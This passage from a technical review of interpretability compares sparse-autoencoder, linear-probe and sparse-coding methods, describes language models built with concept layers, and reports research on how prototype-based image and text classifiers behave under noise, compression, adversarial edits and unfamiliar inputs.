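The choice of baseline explains another disagreement. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2024 that autoencoder probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones at detecting biology-related misuse. Their probes used each unit's highest value in the text rather than its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, the share on which autoencoder probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. When they also gave the ordinary probes a good way to combine information across tokens, the share fell to 8.7%.

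### New combinations of familiar concepts

The living-room unit failed on a new language. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue that linear probes and autoencoders also fail when familiar concepts occur in new combinations, as in a picture of a blue jay with a yellow crown.

The argument starts from the premise that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts' directions must overlap. The illustrative example has three concepts in two dimensions, with at most two concepts active at once. The training data pair the first concept with the second and the second with the third. The test data pair the first with the third, and the task is to tell whether the first concept's strength is above 0.5.

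As an invented example, suppose the concepts dog, grass and snow have strengths from 0 to 1 and directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). A dog of strength 0.8 on grass of strength 0.5 gives the activations (0.8, 0.5). Grass of strength 0.5 with snow of strength 0.6 gives (−0.6, −0.1). In the training data, the first activation is above 0.5 exactly when the dog's strength is above 0.5, so a linear probe that checks only the first activation is always right on that data.

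A dog of strength 0.8 in snow of strength 0.6 gives (0.2, −0.6). The snow cancels most of the dog's contribution, so the probe fails to detect the dog. If all strengths are equally common, the probe misses three quarters of the dogs in snow that it should detect.

Sparse coding avoids this error by solving a small problem for each input. It looks for the fewest concepts whose directions, multiplied by strengths of zero or more, add up to the activations. For (0.2, −0.6), the only solution with at most two concepts is dog at 0.8 and snow at 0.6. In general, for activations y and a dictionary W, it finds the strengths h that minimise

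½ × ‖y − W × h‖² + λ × Σ |h_i|

An autoencoder approximates this search with a single fixed calculation, which it learned from the combinations in its training data.

In theory, the difference could be large in real networks. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that recovering a million concepts, with 100 active at once, requires about 920 dimensions for a method like sparse coding and about 20,000 for a linear method. A typical language model has around 4,000. These figures leave out constant factors, so they indicate only the rough scale.

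In simulations with up to 500 concepts, sparse coding with a learned dictionary was 92% accurate on new combinations of concepts, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With the true dictionary, it stayed near 97% even with 10,000 concepts. But with a learned dictionary, it fell behind the linear probe as the number of concepts grew, because the learned directions were wrong. Autoencoders had the same problem. Keeping an autoencoder's dictionary but replacing its fixed calculation with a proper search hardly helped. The advantage of sparse coding depends on a good dictionary, and nobody yet knows how to learn one at scale.

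Other evidence also suggests that autoencoders learn poor dictionaries. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a simulation with known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them.

The evidence that the linear probe fails is weaker for real language models. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested sparse coding on eight text classification datasets with Gemma-2-2B. It averaged 95.8%, compared with 95.6% for a linear probe and 94.6% for an autoencoder. These were ordinary test sets, since no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text. DeepMind's shifted prompts, which paired harmful requests with new jailbreaks, come fairly close to such a test, and the linear probe was almost perfect on them.

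### Language models with concept layers

Developers can build a language model around named concepts instead of adding readable units to a finished model. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) reviews several such designs for text, many of which use a single concept layer near the output or a list of concepts proposed by a language model. Its own design places concept layers at several depths.

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a general-purpose model of this kind with eight billion parameters. The company's longer report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (June 2026), explains how the model works. Guide Labs first built a system that labels text with more than 33,000 concepts and used it to annotate over a trillion tokens. The model has a concept layer just before its output, so the score for each possible token is an exact sum of contributions from named concepts, unnamed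 concepts the model learned by itself, and a residual. A user can strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining.

Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Guide Labs also trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, and found that the layer makes text prediction slightly worse, by an amount that doesn't grow with scale. These results suggest that a large language model can include a concept layer with little loss in performance, but they don't show how well the model handles unfamiliar text. No published result appears to compare a concept-layer language model with an equivalent dense one under distribution shift.

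Such a comparison would need to measure the named and unnamed parts separately, because the unnamed concepts and the residual together act as a bypass. If unfamiliar text distorts them, correcting a named concept may have as little effect as it did in concept embedding models on noisy photographs.

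## Prototype networks on noisy and unfamiliar images

A readable model can show examples instead of naming concepts. A prototype network compares parts of an image with stored patches from training photographs. It explains the label "goldfinch" by pairing parts of the new photograph with similar-looking parts of known goldfinches. Chaofan Chen and colleagues introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet, in 2019. Its label head receives only the similarity scores, which form a bottleneck much like the concept scores in a CBM, but training needs no concept labels.

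### How the similarities add up

ProtoPNet's backbone turns an image into a grid of feature vectors, one for each region. Each class has a fixed number of prototypes, often ten, which are vectors of the same length. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, give the similarity between a region z and a prototype p as

s = log((‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε))

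where ‖z − p‖² is the squared distance between the two vectors and ε is a small constant. The network keeps each prototype's highest similarity anywhere in the image, and the label head computes a weighted sum of these values for each class. The weights start at 1 for a prototype's own class and −0.5 for every other class. Training first adjusts the backbone and the prototypes, then replaces each prototype with the nearest region from a training image of its class, and finally tunes the weights.

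In this invented example, ε is 0.0001 and the weights still have their starting values.

| Prototype | Squared distance | Similarity | Weight for goldfinch | Weight for warbler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfinch, black cap | 0.1 | 2.40 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Goldfinch, wing bar | 0.5 | 1.10 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Warbler, plain head | 2 | 0.41 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Warbler, streaked breast | 1 | 0.69 | −0.5 | 1 |

Goldfinch scores 2.95 and warbler −0.65. If noise raises the squared distance for the cap from 0.1 to 1, the cap's similarity falls to 0.69, and the goldfinch's lead shrinks from 3.6 to about 1.0. Similarity falls fastest at short distances, so a small change in the features weakens the closest matches most.

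The network measures similarity as the distance between feature vectors, while a person judges the explanation by how similar the patches look. The explanation is useful only if the two agree.

### Compression that people barely see

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, found that a ProtoPNet and a person can disagree about which images look alike. They applied heavy JPEG compression to the photographs of 100 randomly chosen species out of CUB's 200, as might happen when a dataset combines several sources. People can hardly tell the compressed photographs from the originals. The researchers trained ProtoPNets on the mix of compressed and uncompressed photographs, then tested them on photographs with the same pattern of compression and on photographs with none. As a remedy, they trained other ProtoPNets with compression applied at random to half of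 the images, whatever the species.

| Backbone | Trained on mixture, same compression | Trained on mixture, no compression | Remedy, same compression | Remedy, no compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% | 74.7% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% | 76.6% | 77.7% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% | 74.6% | 76.3% |

Half of the species have identical photographs in both test sets, so the overall drop of 31 to 36 points comes entirely from the other half, where accuracy must have fallen by roughly 63 to 72 points. The networks had learned to use compression as a cue to the species, much as the models in TravelingBirds learned to use backgrounds.

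The experiment shows a limit to diagnosing a model from its prototypes. A pair of patches shows where the network found a match, but not which property of the patch produced it. The explanation showed matching patches of bird and gave no sign that the match depended on compression, but when Hoffmann and colleagues removed the compression, the similarities dropped sharply and other prototypes ranked highest. The experiment doesn't show that prototypes make a model less robust, because it doesn't include a dense network, which might well have learned the same shortcut.

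The remedy nearly closed the gap between the two test sets. It also sacrificed little accuracy compared with ProtoPNets trained on ordinary CUB, which scored 75.8%, 79.6% and 76.4% with the same three backbones. The similarities became steadier, though compression still affected them somewhat.

In another experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues added noise too faint to see and made the networks match a prototype of a bird's head to a bird's belly, while the predicted species stayed correct. The noise moved at least one of the top five prototypes in at least 93% of the images they tried. Training on such noise cut this rate to about 30% but lowered ordinary accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, show more generally that someone with access to a model can deliberately make its prototypes uninformative.

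### How PIP-Net abstains

An ordinary classifier's class probabilities add up to 1, so a model trained on cat and dog breeds has to divide them among those breeds even when the photograph shows a car. PIP-Net, the patch-based model from the debugging study, can instead give every class a score near zero. In *PIP-Net*, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) count this as the model abstaining.

For each image region, PIP-Net divides a total of 1 among all its prototypes. A prototype's presence score s_k is the largest share it gets in any region. The score for class c is

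o_c = Σ w_ck × s_k, with every weight w_ck ≥ 0

Training pushes most weights to exactly zero, so a CUB prediction uses only about four prototypes for the predicted species. At test time, the model ignores presence scores below 0.1. Suppose a cat breed has two prototypes with weights 6 and 5. A cat image with presence scores of 0.9 and 0.8 gets a total score of 5.4 + 4.0 = 9.4 for that breed, while a car image with presence scores of 0.03 and 0.05 gets 0.

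A car can score zero even though the shares in each of its regions add up to 1. A region may match nothing in particular, and an even split among 768 prototypes gives each a share of about 0.001, far below the cut-off. A region can also match a prototype that no class uses. In the cat-and-dog model, only 172 prototypes have a nonzero weight for any breed.

Nauta and colleagues trained a separate PIP-Net on each of three datasets (37 cat and dog breeds, CUB's 200 bird species and 196 car models) and tested each network on images from the other two. They set a threshold for each class so that the network accepted 95% of familiar images. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images each network rejected.

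| Trained on | Cats and dogs | Birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | – | 87.1% | 99.1% |
| Birds | 91.9% | – | 98.9% |
| Cars | 94.4% | 92.2% | – |

Nauta and colleagues did not compare PIP-Net with a detector of unfamiliar images built on a dense model. A nearest-neighbour check on the same backbone's features might do as well or better. The task is also fairly easy, because cars and cats share few parts. PIP-Net's figures may not carry over to a new bird species, since the detectors tested earlier on withheld CUB species missed most of the unfamiliar birds, although they used a different model.

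### Familiar-looking mistakes

PIP-Net abstains only if an image matches none of the prototypes that count towards a class. A strong but wrong match raises a class score just as a correct one does, so it triggers no warning. The weights are also non-negative, so nothing in the image can lower a class score. For example, the colour of a lesser goldfinch's back could not lower the score for "American goldfinch".

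The *Supplementary material for PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) reports that the cat-and-dog model gave zero scores to images without animals. It gave a water buffalo low but nonzero scores because the buffalo looked somewhat like a black dog.

Large weights can also turn a weak match into a high score. Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*, found that PIP-Net's weights averaged 14.1 for the blue jay and 8.7 for the green jay. With those weights, a presence score of 0.3 for a blue jay prototype adds 4.2, more than the 3.5 from a score of 0.4 for a green jay prototype. In one example, PIP-Net misclassified a fish crow as a common raven. The closest match was to a crow's feathers, but a weaker match to a hooked beak had a larger weight. Separate abstention thresholds for each class can account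 for these differences in weights, but they don't change which class scores highest.

Saralajew and colleagues designed a label head that also counts the absence of a feature as evidence. For example, the lack of a broad beak counts against "cardinal". It scored 87.8% on ordinary CUB photographs, compared with 84.3% for PIP-Net with the same backbone.

### What a robustness bound covers

The same head comes with a mathematical guarantee that no sufficiently small change to its input can alter a correct prediction. The proof starts from the fact that moving a point by a length e changes its distance to any prototype by at most e. The head computes similarity as exp(−distance / σ), where σ sets how quickly similarity fades, so each similarity can change by at most a factor of exp(e / σ). In the simplest case, where all prototypes share one σ and only present features count, the prediction is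 safe if

e < (σ / 2) × log(p_right / p_rival)

where p_right is the score of the correct class and p_rival that of its closest competitor. With scores of 0.8 and 0.2 and σ = 1, the prediction withstands any change shorter than 0.69.

The guarantee covers changes to the image only if the model compares raw pixels with its prototypes. If a backbone processes the image first, the guarantee covers changes to the features instead, and a change to the image too faint to see can still alter those features substantially. The guarantee also doesn't cover heavy noise, new backgrounds or unfamiliar species.

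Saralajew and colleagues tested versions without a backbone on MNIST's handwritten digits, allowing changes of length 1, which is equivalent to turning one black pixel white if pixel values run from 0 to 1. A version trained for robustness classified 87.8% of digits correctly, and 62.8% under a standard set of attacks, but the guarantee covered only 15.2%. A version with a more flexible distance measure classified 84.5% correctly under attack, but the guarantee covered none of its predictions. The guarantee is therefore too loose to show which model is more robust in practice.

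### Altered text

The best evidence that prototypes help comes from text classification. *Robust Text Classification* (Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues, 2023) compared three language models with and without a prototype layer, training the same backbone layers in each version. Each prototype represented a whole text. The models sorted news stories and encyclopedia articles by topic and film reviews by sentiment. Five attack programs misspelled words or swapped them for others, such as "wind" for "breeze", until the prediction changed.

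The prototype layer lowered the attacks' success rate in all 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack, from an average of 60% to 38%. Sourati and colleagues also tested the models on a fixed set of altered texts that had already fooled other models and on a public set of altered sentences, and the prototype versions were more accurate in 45 of 48 comparisons. On the public set, accuracy rose from 30–44% to 50–66%.

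The comparison is fair and the result is consistent, but small edits chosen to fool a model differ from text from a new source. Training the ordinary models on altered texts worked better than adding prototypes in 32 of 45 comparisons, but it requires examples of the alterations in advance. Networks with few prototypes were less robust, so keeping the list of prototypes short enough for a person to read may lose some of the robustness.

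### Corruption tests in 2025 and 2026

On heavily corrupted images, recent prototype networks still lose much of their accuracy. *ProtoTTA* (Abootorabi, Mousavi and colleagues, 2026) tested three image models on 13 corruptions at the highest severity, and a text model on reviews with typing errors in 20% to 80% of the words. The researchers also tried to recover accuracy by adapting the models to unlabelled test data. The table shows the best result from general adaptation methods, which ignore the prototypes, and the best from their own.

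| Model and data | Clean | Corrupted | General adaptation | Prototype-based adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoViT, birds | 85.4% | 51.9% | 58.9% | 60.1% |
| ProtoPNet, prostate tissue | 63.4% | 31.6% | 55.7% | 55.8% |
| ProtoPFormer, dogs | 90.8% | 52.8% | 57.2% | 57.7% |
| ProtoLens, reviews | 92.0% | 80.8% | 80.8% | 81.3% |

The three image models lost 32 to 38 points. On tissue images with added noise, ProtoPNet averaged 13%, worse than the 20% expected from random guessing among five classes.

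ProtoTTA selects images that strongly match at least one prototype and treats the model's prediction for each as correct. It then adjusts a few of the backbone's settings so that the predicted class's prototypes match either clearly or not at all. If the prediction is wrong, this can reinforce the mistake, as it can with CONDA. Abootorabi and colleagues report that ProtoTTA consistently beats the alternatives, but its lead over the best general method is at most 1.2 points. On tissue images, it led only when they combined it with a general method. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on the prototypes, although ProtoTTA, unlike its closest competitor, doesn't need the original training images.

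Blur was the hardest corruption to repair for all three image models. Abootorabi and colleagues suggest that matching patches depends on fine local detail, which blur removes. That is plausible, but their comparison does not include a dense network, which also uses fine detail.

Noise can also produce false matches. In one example, ProtoViT matched the beak and crown in a noisy image of a bronzed cowbird to prototypes of a crested auklet, and predicted that species. If noise has the same effect on PIP-Net, the model would give a confident wrong answer instead of abstaining. PIP-Net's published rejection tests don't show whether this happens, because they used undamaged photographs of other kinds of objects.

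*Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) compares a prototype classifier with other training methods on corrupted images. On CIFAR-10-C, the prototype classifier was the most accurate at every level of corruption severity, but its average lead over ordinary adversarial training was only 0.57 points. It was also trained on adversarial examples, so most of its robustness may come from that training.
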